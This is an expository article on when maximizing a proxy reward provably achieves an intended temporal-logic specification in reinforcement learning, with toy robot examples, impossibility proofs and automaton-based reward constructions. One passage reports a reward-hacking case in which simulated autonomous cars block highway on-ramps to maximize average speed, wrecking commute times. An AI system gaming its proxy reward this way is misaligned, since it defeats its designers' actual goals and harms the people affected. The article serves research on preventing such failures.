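# When maximizing a proxy reward provably optimizes the intended specification

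## What a guarantee about a proxy reward says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. The designers choose the reward so that an agent that collects a lot of it does what they want, but this is hard to do exactly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws, many of which are hard to measure. In practice the agent maximizes a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *specification*, the goal the designers have in mind. The specification may itself be a reward function (the true reward) or a condition on behaviour over time, such as "always stay in lane".

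For some pairs of proxy and specification, anything that maximizes the proxy provably does as well as possible on the specification. For others, there is only a weaker theorem or a small counterexample. The theorems differ in how much they imply about the agent's behaviour, and in which environments and behaviours they cover. A toy problem with two routes shows both differences.

### A robot, a charger and a stairwell

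A delivery robot with a low battery stands in a hall. It must eventually reach its charger and must never enter the stairwell. The short route takes two steps and runs along the top of the stairs, where the robot has a one in ten chance of falling into the stairwell, which it cannot leave. The long route takes six steps and carries no risk. The robot can also wait in the hall. Once it sets off, it cannot turn back, and once it reaches the charger, it stays there.

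Researchers model such a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the hall, the points along each route, the charger, the stairwell), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action (such as the 0.1 probability of slipping). A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. These probabilities can depend on the whole history, so "wait three steps, then take the long route" is a policy. Tossing a coin to choose a route is also a policy.

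Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for conditions on infinite behaviour, and it can state the robot's goal exactly. It builds conditions from plain facts and a few operators:

- "Always" (□) requires a fact at every step: always outside the stairwell.
- "Eventually" (◇) requires it at some step: eventually at the charger.
- "Next" (○) refers to the following step. "Always, if at the charger, then next at the charger" means that the robot never undocks.
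- "Until" (U) joins two facts. "Outside the stairwell until at the charger" holds if the robot does reach the charger and keeps out of the stairwell up to then.

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, write tasks of this type with "until". That version is slightly weaker than the robot's goal because it would permit a fall after charging, but this robot never leaves the charger, so the two are equivalent here. The value of a policy under an LTL specification is the probability that its behaviour satisfies the formula. This is 1 for the long route, 0.9 for the short route and 0 for waiting forever. *Regret* is the gap between a policy's true value and the best achievable value, so the short route has a regret of 0.1.

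The usual objective is *discounted reward*, the sum of all rewards with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ to the power t, for some γ below 1. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the charger and γ is 0.9, arriving at step k earns it γ^k/(1 − γ). The expected discounted reward is 0.9⁶/0.1, or 5.31, for the long route and 0.9 × 0.9²/0.1, or 7.29, for the short route. A robot that maximizes this proxy therefore takes the short route and ends up in the stairwell one time in ten. Four extra steps of discounting reduce the reward by about a third, which outweighs a 10% risk of getting none.

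*Limit-average reward*, the long-run mean reward per step, is unaffected by the delay. With the same reward of 1 per step at the charger, the long route gets 1, the short route 0.9 and waiting 0, which equal their probabilities of success. But limit-average reward is also unaffected by anything else that happens only finitely often. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two policies that both take one action forever and the other actions at most once. Limit-average reward cannot rank one of these policies above the other, although LTL can.

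Some rewards need memory. Suppose a caretaker carries the fallen robot up to the charger. A reward that depends only on the current step gives it the same reward as a robot that never fell. A *reward machine*, a reward function with a finite memory of past steps, can separate the two cases. It has an internal state that can change at each step, and the reward depends on both that state and the step. Two states are enough for the robot, "has fallen" and "has not fallen". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a three-state machine for a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, where the states stand for no visit, one visit, and more than one.

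### Four kinds of guarantee

Maximizing the discounted proxy led the robot to take the wrong route. The obvious fix is a penalty. If the robot receives −20 for every step in the stairwell, the short route scores 8.1 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 20), or −8.91, and the best policy under the proxy is to take the long route immediately. That policy is also optimal for the specification.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a proxy as *optimality-preserving* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the specification. Some policies that are optimal for the specification may not be optimal for the proxy. For example, a robot that waits three steps and then takes the long route also meets the specification with probability 1, but the delay reduces its proxy reward. Excluding these slower policies does no harm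 if the designer wants only one good policy.

A proxy is *order-preserving* if it ranks all policies as the true reward does. That is a stronger property, and the penalized proxy lacks it:

| Policy | Proxy value (γ = 0.9) | Probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long route | 5.31 | 1 |
| Wait in the hall forever | 0 | 0 |
| Take the short route | −8.91 | 0.9 |

The best policy is in its right place and the other two have changed places. A robot that never charges scores higher than one that succeeds nine times in ten. So a proxy can preserve the optimum and still misrank the rest. (The implication does hold the other way round, since identical rankings have identical tops.)

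*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) makes the same distinction between tasks given as a set of acceptable policies and tasks given as an ordering of policies. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot express every ordering. In an example from *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, a policy picks action A or B in each of two states, and the desired ordering ranks the two policies that use both actions above the two that use the same action in both states. Every policy spends half its time in each state, so its value is the sum of one contribution from each state. The values of the first two policies must therefore add up to the same total as the values of the other two, which means the first two can't both rank above the others. Reward machines and LTL can both express this ordering.

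A *regret bound* allows the policy to be suboptimal but limits the loss. The original proxy, without the penalty, led to the short route and a regret of 0.1. Here that means one fall in ten attempts, and whether it is small depends on how bad a fall is. Proving a regret bound requires a measure of how far the proxy is from the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an angle between the two reward functions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of distances and proves that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret.

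The last kind of guarantee requires only that the result be at least as good as the policy from which training started, with no comparison to the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use this threshold to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimized for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. One of their tests is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated in ordinary human driving. But when the autonomous cars were optimized for average speed, they blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same threshold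 and derives, under its own assumptions, that an optimal policy for the repaired reward does not fall below it.

The value of such a guarantee depends on the starting point. If the robot begins by tossing a coin between waiting and the long route, it succeeds half the time, and a proxy that moves it to the short route counts as an improvement. If it begins on the long route, the same move makes it worse. A regret bound doesn't determine whether the robot improves, because a robot that starts out perfect and ends with a regret of 0.1 has become worse, while one that starts out very badly can improve and still have a regret close to 1.

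### Which environments and which policies

The penalty of 20 worked because the slip probability was 0.1. If the floor is less polished and the robot slips one time in a hundred, the short route scores 8.1 × (0.99 − 0.01 × 20), or 6.40, against 5.31 for the long one. The proxy-optimal robot then takes the short route again, although the long route is still the only safe one. A penalty above 33.4 would make it take the long route, but only until the slip probability falls further. For a penalty c and slip probability p, the short route scores higher whenever p is below 0.344/(1 + c), and no finite c brings that threshold to zero. Raising γ also lowers the threshold without bringing it to zero.

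So each slip probability above zero has a penalty that works, but no single penalty works for all of them. The first statement is a *fixed-environment* guarantee, which is useful to a designer who knows the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually doesn't know them in advance, although the agent can sample the environment. Alur and colleagues therefore require a translation from specification to reward to use only the states, actions, initial state, labels and specification, and to preserve optimality whatever the transition probabilities are. They also prove that for some "eventually" goals no discounted reward meets this requirement, even with memory.

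Tuning the penalty to a known environment does not always help either. Littman and colleagues consider an agent with two actions. One passes through a bad state for a single step and then reaches the goal. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The aim is to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is better for every p below 1. With γ at 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, any r above 0.16 gives the right choice at p = 0.1. At p = 0.3 no penalty does. Getting stuck costs 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 discounted visits to the bad state, so the better action incurs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 expected visits and the worse action exactly 1, and a higher penalty only widens the gap in the wrong direction. (A large enough *bonus* for bad states would technically work, as the paper observes,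 at the price of rewarding the agent for bumping into things.)

Some guarantees hold in every environment. Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step for some function Φ of states, leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the transition probabilities. Other equivalences hold only for particular transition probabilities. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward fitted in one environment can be essentially arbitrary in a second, wherever their transition probabilities differ. This matters for the common practice of training in simulation and deploying on a physical machine. The distances in *STARC* also depend on the transition probabilities, so their regret bounds apply only to a particular environment.

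Whether a proxy is safe also depends on the set of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, and the proxy gives 1 for each. There are eight possible sets of rooms, and the proxy and the true reward don't strictly disagree on any pair of them, so the proxy is safe on these deterministic policies. It becomes unsafe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning the attic for certain has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 has a lower proxy value, 0.9, but a higher true value, 1.8. Even on the deterministic policies, the proxy would be unsafe if the true reward for the kitchen were 3, because it would score the attic and bedroom together (true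 value 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

### Maximizing and training

The theorem for an optimality-preserving proxy applies only to policies that maximize the proxy, and training may stop before it finds one. Skalse and colleagues give this as a key reason for their strict definition: "we cannot assume that agents will find an optimal policy". In the table above, a robot that starts on the short route and discovers waiting before the long route will raise its proxy value from −8.91 to 0 while its chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0. If training ends there, the theorem still holds but doesn't apply to the policy the robot learned. This is the reason to want a proxy that preserves the whole ordering of policies.

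Alur and colleagues call a reduction *robust* if, for any tolerance ε on the specification, there is a tolerance ε′ on the proxy such that every policy within ε′ of the proxy optimum is within ε of the true one. The value of ε′ may depend on the environment. For the robot with the penalty of 20 and a slip probability of 0.1, the short route has a negative proxy value on average, because the falls outweigh the successes. Waiting forever is worth 0 and the long route at most 5.31, so a policy that takes the long route with probability q has a proxy value of at most 5.31q. Its true loss is at most 1 − q, and therefore at most its proxy shortfall divided by 5.31. If a robot ends training 0.5 short of the best proxy value, its probability of success is at most 0.094 below the optimum. A robot that waits in the hall is 5.31 short, so the bound on its loss is 1.

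## Temporal goals that no fixed discounted reward can express

Suppose the delivery robot's long route takes 30 steps, and the short route still takes two but succeeds only six times in ten. The robot gets a reward of 1 when it arrives at the charger and nothing otherwise. (A reward of 1 for every step spent there would multiply all values by 1/(1 − γ) without changing their order.) With γ at 0.9, the long route is worth 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, and the short route is worth 0.6 × 0.9², or about 0.49. A robot that maximizes this reward therefore takes the short route, even though it ends in the stairwell four times in ten.

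Raising γ above about 0.982 corrects the ranking, because γ²⁸ then exceeds 0.6 and the long route scores higher. But for any fixed γ below 1, the robot still chooses the wrong route if the long route takes enough steps. This happens from 53 steps when γ is 0.99 and from 513 steps when γ is 0.999.

This problem arises only when outcomes depend on chance. In a deterministic environment, a policy either reaches the goal at step N and scores γ^N, or never reaches it and scores 0. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing the discounted value here selects the fastest successful policy for every γ between 0 and 1.

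### Memory does not help

Alur and colleagues prove that even rewards more elaborate than a reward on arrival, such as progress bonuses, penalties, or a reward machine, are not enough. For the goal "eventually at the charger", they describe a set of states and actions for which every discounted reward machine, with any γ below 1, fails under some choice of transition probabilities.

Their four-state example can be adapted to the robot with a small change. From the hall, the robot can go directly to the charger, which works with probability p and otherwise leaves it stuck in the stairwell permanently. Or it can wait for a lift, which comes with probability q at each step and takes it to the charger. If q is above 0, however small, the lift eventually comes with probability 1, so waiting is better whenever p is below 1. Suppose that some reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and some γ give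 the right choice for all p and q.

1. Set p to 1 and q to 0. The direct route always works and the lift never comes, so going directly must earn more discounted reward than waiting forever. Call the difference ε.
2. All rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γ^t/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/2. Going directly then earns at least ε/2 more than any run that spends its first t steps waiting, however well that run ends.
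3. Raise q slightly above 0. The lift is now certain to come, but for small enough q it almost never comes within the first t steps. An early lift is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), so a small enough q keeps its average contribution below ε/8.
4. Lower p slightly below 1, by so little that the direct route loses at most ε/4.

The direct route still scores at least ε/8 higher, so the robot takes it and succeeds with probability p, although waiting would have succeeded with probability 1. This contradicts the assumption that the reward works for all p and q.

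The error can be large. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, and a 0.01 probability per step that the lift comes, waiting has an expected discounted return of about 0.74. The direct route, which works with probability p, has an expected return of 9p, so the robot chooses it even if it works only one time in ten.

The proof uses only the facts that the reward is bounded and that γ discounts it, so the result also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. As with the stairwell penalty, the failure arises because the designer has to fix the reward and γ without knowing p and q. A designer who knows p and q can avoid it by choosing γ close enough to 1.

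Alur and colleagues note that the proof adapts to safety goals such as "always outside the stairwell". For example, suppose the robot must choose between two rooms. The floor of room A either collapses at once or holds forever, with equal probability. The floor of room B gives way with probability q at each step. At q = 0 room B is always safe, so a correct reward must favour it by some margin. A tiny increase in q changes the discounted value of room B only slightly, so the robot still goes there. But its probability of staying safe forever in room B has dropped from 1 to 0, below the 1/2 that room A offers. This happens because discounted values change continuously with the transition probabilities, while the probability of meeting a temporal goal can jump.

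*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods such as Q-learning have this problem because they assign γ^k to a run that first reaches its target at step k. The paper also explains why a failure on "eventually" goals affects the rest of LTL. Once an automaton tracks progress on an LTL formula, the best probability of satisfying the formula equals the best probability of reaching the states from which the agent can succeed with certainty.

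### What averages can and cannot express

Limit-average reward removes the penalty for delay, which is enough to express "eventually" and "always" goals. Alur and colleagues prove this with a two-state machine. For "eventually at the charger", the machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot first arrives and 1 per step from then on, so the expected average reward equals the probability of success. For "always outside the stairwell", it gives 1 per step until the robot first falls in and 0 afterwards.

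These proxies are order-preserving in every environment, because the machine depends only on whether the robot is at the charger, or in the stairwell, at each step. The drawback is that they give the robot no incentive to act quickly.

Average reward fails on a slightly harder goal, in which the robot must patrol a building and keep returning to the charger forever. In LTL this is □◇b, "always eventually b", where b is a label that marks the steps at the charger. With a reward of 1 for each step at the charger, a patrol that returns every 100 steps averages only 0.01. If a risky shortcut has an even chance of docking the robot permanently and otherwise destroys it, the shortcut averages 0.5, so the robot takes it even though the patrol is certain to meet the goal. A machine with memory could keep giving that reward for 100 steps after each visit, which would raise the patrol's average to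 about 1. But a patrol that returns every 10,000 steps would then average about 0.01, although it is also certain to meet the goal.

Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no limit-average machine that reads only labels can work for "infinitely often b" in every environment. A machine with finitely many states must eventually enter a loop if it reads b at every step, or if it reads only blanks (steps without b). Every loop on b must have a higher average reward than every loop on blanks, because in some environment the robot must choose between exactly those two. Since there are finitely many such loops, the difference in average reward is always at least some ε > 0.

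The next step is to build a run in which b occurs rarely but infinitely often. Every finite machine has a set of states that it cannot leave once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Let u be a state on some loop on blanks in this set. The environment sends the machine round this loop m times, then produces one b and whatever labels bring the machine back to u, and repeats this forever. The run contains infinitely many b's, so it meets the goal with certainty. But as m grows, its average reward approaches that of the blank loop, and for large enough m it is at least ε/2 below that of any loop on b.

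Suppose the robot can choose between this run and a gamble that leads to a loop on b with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. If p is just below 1, the gamble still has the higher average reward, so the robot takes it and gives up guaranteed success.

The theorem applies to a single machine that is fixed in advance and reads only labels. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed, and *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* later proved that one always exists. In general, neither temporal logic nor rewards can replace the other. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the policy orderings they can express, and finds that LTL, limit-average rewards and discounted reward machines can each express a task that the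 other two cannot.

### When the environment is known

Even when the designer knows the environment, a suitable reward that depends only on the current step (a *Markov* reward) may not exist.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this with its example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can stay at home or drive to the station, from which it must return, and all transitions are deterministic. Every successful policy ends with the car at home forever, so its limit-average reward is the reward for one step at home. A car that never leaves gets the same average, so any reward that makes success optimal also makes never refuelling optimal. Discounting doesn't help either. When the car gets back from the station, it is in the same state as at the start and faces the same future rewards, so if leaving was optimal the first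 time, it is optimal again.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers a related problem, in which the reward must give every acceptable policy the highest value and every other policy less. The paper proves that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward does this. DeepMind (2021) illustrates the result with a robot that should go all the way round a central obstacle on a grid, in either direction. If the clockwise and counterclockwise policies are both optimal, then moving in either direction is optimal in every cell on the way round, because each policy passes through all of them. Under a Markov reward, any policy made up of optimal actions is itself optimal, including one that moves clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next. A robot following that policy paces between the two cells and never gets round the obstacle.

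This example is weaker evidence than the petrol station if the designer only wants good behaviour. Rewarding only clockwise moves would send the robot round the obstacle, and the only loss is that the robot would never go anticlockwise. Alur and colleagues call such a reward optimality-preserving, and no Markov reward has this property for the car.

In a known environment with finitely many states, a designer can use a linear program to check in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are the discounted frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring the acceptable policies to tie with each other and beat the rest therefore gives linear constraints on the reward. These constraints only need to compare the acceptable policies with policies that differ from one of them in a single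 state. The program maximizes the margin by which the acceptable policies beat the others, and if the largest possible margin is zero, no reward works.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* applies this test to random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people want done, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a designer will run into the problem. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

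*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects to treating a goal as a set or ranking of policies. One counterexample in the earlier paper requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues start instead from preferences over finite histories and lotteries between them. They prove that a Markov reward can express such preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom. The fifth requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The utility u of a history h then satisfies u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step.

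The goal of visiting the station exactly once violates their axiom. One visit is better than none, but if an earlier visit precedes both, the comparison is between two visits and one, and the preference reverses. Representing this reversal would require a negative γ(t). "Eventually at the charger" satisfies the axiom, with r = 0 and γ = 1 for ordinary steps and r = 1 and γ = 0 for the step of arrival. So the reachability goal does have a Markov reward if the discount factor can equal 1. The failure that the theorem of Alur and colleagues proves comes from a discount factor that always stays below 1.

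### Discounting with a checker at the end

Training language models on mathematics problems is a practical case of an "eventually" goal. The model writes its reasoning and answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program then returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Long answers take more computation, so developers have a reason to discount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that discounting need not reduce accuracy if γ is close enough to 1. A policy that is optimal for all γ sufficiently near 1 has the highest probability of success and, among policies that share that probability, the shortest successful answers on average.

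The reason is visible in an expansion around γ = 1. Let p be a policy's probability of success, L the average length of its successful answers, and H the maximum length. The discounted value is

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + error,

where the error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)². As γ approaches 1, everything except p vanishes, so a policy with a lower p eventually loses. If two policies have the same p, the next term decides, and the shorter one wins. For the robot with the 30-step route, "close enough" means above 0.982. Past that point it takes the long route, and it would also prefer this route to an equally safe one of 40 steps.

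None of this conflicts with the impossibility theorem, because Ayoub and colleagues first fix the problem, the maximum length and a finite set of policies, and then show that a suitable γ exists. The difference in value between two policies is a polynomial in γ, which is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots, so no ranking changes once γ exceeds the largest root below 1. A finite collection of problems has finitely many such thresholds, and any γ above the largest works for all of them. For an infinite collection, there may be no such γ below 1.

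They also derive a bound on how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be, but it is impractical for language models. The required distance from 1 shrinks at least exponentially with the number of states, and the states are token sequences, whose number grows exponentially with length. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues search for γ by lowering it until training accuracy starts to fall.

At γ = 0.9999, cutting 100 tokens from an answer raises its discounted reward by about 1%. A policy that saves 100 tokens on every problem can therefore lose almost 1% of its correct answers and still score higher.

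In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted only the reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct scored 91.1% with and without discounting, but discounting shortened its average answer from 218 tokens to 170. Llama 3 8B-Instruct went from 80.9% to 81.1% with answers 13% shorter. Results were more mixed on harder problems. With discounting, Phi-4 rose from 51% to 61% on one competition set and fell from 36.9% to 35.7% on another, with answers about a third shorter on both.

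The accuracy stayed stable partly because Ayoub and colleagues selected for it. They reported the discounted run with the shortest answers among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's. When they varied γ on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts when γ is too far from 1.

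## Building rewards from automata that preserve the optimal policies

A designer can build the reward for a temporal goal from the formula that expresses it. The usual method translates the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time, and attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions. The first scheme of this kind for learning in an unknown environment could lead the agent to the wrong policy. Later schemes preserve the optimal policies if a parameter is close enough to 1, and a construction from 2024 needs no parameter.

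### From a formula to a product

A *Büchi automaton* marks some of its transitions as accepting, and it accepts a run if the run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The *ω-regular* goals are those that these automata can express, and they include every LTL goal.

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a software tool for testing such rewards and illustrates it with a gambler. The gambler starts with 5 units, bets 1, 2 or 3 units at a time on a fair coin, and wants to reach 7 units without dropping to 1 unit more than once. An automaton for this goal can use four states: the gambler has not yet dropped to 1 unit, has done so once, has reached the goal, or has failed. The only accepting transition is the loop from the goal-reached state back to itself.

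The next step is to combine the environment and the automaton into a *product*. Each product state is a pair, such as "3 units, at 1 once", and each bet updates both parts. The agent can run the product without knowing any transition probabilities, because it only needs to take a step in the environment, read the label and update the automaton. The product also supplies the memory the goal requires, so the agent can choose its action from the current pair alone.

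Since the bets are fair, the gambler's expected wealth stays at 5, so the chance of finishing with 7 cannot exceed 5/7. The gambler can achieve exactly 5/7, without ever holding 1 unit, by betting 2 units when holding 5, 3 when holding 3 and 1 when holding 6. The tool learned a strategy that also reaches this maximum and avoids 1 unit. It can check such a strategy with a model checker, a program that computes the probability of success from the full model.

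The long-run behaviour of a product depends on its *end components*, which are sets of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and reach any state from any other. Under any policy, a run settles in an end component with probability 1. For a Büchi automaton, an end component is *accepting* if it contains an accepting transition, because an agent inside it can take that transition infinitely often. The highest probability of meeting the goal therefore equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component.

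A designer who knew the possible transitions could compute these components and reward the agent for reaching one. In reinforcement learning the designer often doesn't know them, so most schemes reward each accepting transition as it happens. But a run that eventually fails can also include accepting transitions, and a risky plan can produce them more often than a safe one.

### Where rewards from Rabin pairs fail

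Deterministic Büchi automata, which have only one possible transition for each label, cannot express some goals. One example is "eventually always at the charger", because the labels seen so far never determine whether the current stay at the charger is the final one. A *Rabin automaton* can express this goal. It has a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run makes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Here B contains the transitions for steps spent away from the charger, and G contains those for steps spent at it.

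In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues turned these pairs into rewards for model-free learning, in which the agent does not estimate the transition probabilities. The designer picks one pair, and the agent receives a penalty for each transition in B, a reward for each transition in G, and nothing otherwise. They claimed that whenever some policy meets the goal with certainty, there is a pair for which every reward-maximizing policy also does, given a large enough ratio of penalty to reward and a discount factor close enough to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refute this claim with two small environments.

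One is a grid of two rows and two columns. The agent starts in the top left cell and can either rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The goal is to eventually stay forever in either the top right or the bottom left cell, without ever entering the bottom right cell. An agent that goes once and then rests always succeeds.

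The automaton for this goal has one Rabin pair for each good cell. Under the pair for the top right cell, resting in the bottom left cell is no better than failing, so an agent that lands there moves again, reaching the forbidden cell with probability p and returning to the start with probability 1 − p. Its probability x of ending up in the top right cell from the start satisfies x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). Under the other pair, the probability of ending up in the bottom left cell is 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both probabilities are 2/3, although another policy would succeed with certainty. Changing the sizes of the rewards does not help, because the designer has to pick the pair before the agent finds out where it will land.

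The other environment needs only one pair, whose B is empty. The goal is to visit green cells infinitely often and avoid a forbidden cell. The safe action lets the agent visit a green cell on every other step forever. The risky action leads with probability p to a green cell where the agent can stay, and otherwise to the forbidden cell. With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, the safe action averages 1/2 per step and the risky action averages p, so the agent chooses the risky action whenever p is above 1/2. This is the same mistake as the patrol robot's shortcut, and a higher penalty cannot correct it because B contains no transitions to penalize.

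### A jump to a rewarded sink

The repair by Hahn and colleagues starts with a different automaton, a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*. It begins in a part without accepting transitions, guesses something about the rest of the run, and is deterministic from then on. For the grid, it guesses either "only the top right cell from now on" or "only the bottom left cell from now on", and any later step that violates the guess sends it to a trap. In the product, guessing is an extra action. The agent can therefore move, see where it has landed, and then guess correctly, so it no longer has to choose a pair in advance.

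These automata can express every ω-regular goal. Büchi automata with unrestricted guessing can too, but an agent using them might need to know future labels to guess well.

The repair also changes how accepting transitions earn reward. On each one, the agent jumps to a new sink state with probability 1 − ζ, for some ζ below 1, and otherwise continues as before. It gets a reward of 1 for every step in the sink and 0 elsewhere, so its limit-average reward equals its probability of reaching the sink. The frequency of accepting transitions no longer matters as long as they continue forever. A patrol that makes one every 10,000 steps still makes infinitely many, so it reaches the sink with probability 1.

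The drawback is that the agent can also reach the sink from accepting transitions it takes before failing. To bound this error, fix a policy in the product. Let a be its probability of meeting the goal and p(ζ) its probability of reaching the sink.

1. A run that meets the goal makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it reaches the sink with probability 1. Hence p(ζ) is at least a.
2. A run that ends in failure can reach the sink only before it settles. If it makes k accepting transitions by then, the probability of a jump is 1 − ζ^k, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions the policy makes before settling. Then p(ζ) is at most a + (1 − ζ)f.
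3. It is enough to consider policies that choose one fixed action in each product state, and there are finitely many of them. Let f_max be the largest f among them, and let δ be the difference in a between the best policies and the next best.
4. Suppose (1 − ζ)f_max is below δ. A suboptimal policy then has p(ζ) < a + δ. This is at most the success probability of the best policy, which in turn is at most that policy's probability of reaching the sink. So no suboptimal policy maximizes the proxy.

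With f_max = 40 and δ = 0.1, the condition is (1 − ζ) × 40 < 0.1, so any ζ above 0.9975 works. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and makes no accepting transitions when it fails. Another succeeds with probability 0.8 and makes 200 accepting transitions on every failing run, for an average of 0.2 × 200 = 40. At ζ = 0.99, the worse policy reaches the sink with probability 0.97 and the better one with probability 0.9, so the agent chooses the worse one. At ζ = 0.9975, the worse policy's probability drops to 0.88 and the agent chooses correctly. The ranking is correct for ζ above about 0.9966, so the bound is only slightly stricter than this example requires.

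Both f_max and δ depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of the approach and report that in practice people set the parameter to a large default value.

If some policy meets the goal with certainty, however, every ζ between 0 and 1 works. That policy reaches the sink with probability 1, so any policy that maximizes the proxy must do so too. A policy that sometimes fails has a finite path to a set of states from which it makes no more accepting transitions. If that path contains k accepting transitions, the agent passes them all without jumping to the sink with probability ζ^k > 0. It can never reach the sink from there, so its probability of reaching the sink is below 1.

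An experiment shows how far training can fall short of what this theorem guarantees. In an environment called "deferred", the agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure, while the second has none until it reaches an accepting component at the end. By the theorem, the second chain has the higher proxy value for every ζ. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, its proxy value at ζ = 0.5 differs from 1 by only about one in a million.

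Hahn and colleagues trained the agent for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. They used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. For ζ near 0, the estimates for the two chains were indistinguishable, so the tool, which picks at random among actions that look equally good, succeeded half the time. As they raised ζ, the success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for the bad chain kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

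They also tested the method on 21 small models, including both counterexamples to the Rabin scheme, and the model checker confirmed the learned success probability on all of them. In 19 of these models, a policy could succeed with probability 1, so in principle any ζ would have worked. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how to find ζ when the best policy sometimes fails.

The choice of automaton also affects training, even when the candidates accept exactly the same runs. In the *Mungojerrie* paper, Hahn and colleagues compare two automata for the goal "eventually always x, or infinitely often y". The agent enters one of two long chains at random, and one of them shows many x's before switching to y's forever. With the first automaton, a long stretch of x's can lead the agent to commit too early to the guess "always x". After 2,000 episodes, agents with the first automaton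 mostly learned strategies that succeed half the time, while agents with the second reliably learned strategies that succeed with certainty.

### Two discount factors

The sink method maximizes a probability without discounting, so Q-learning may never lower its value estimates if they all start at 1. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out this problem in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and therefore use a discounted reward on the same kind of product, with two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. In every other state, it gets no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1.

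An agent that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. The factor γ_B has the same role as ζ, since discounting by γ_B affects the value in the same way as a probability 1 − γ_B that the run ends at each accepting state. The factor γ slightly reduces the value with each step between accepting states.

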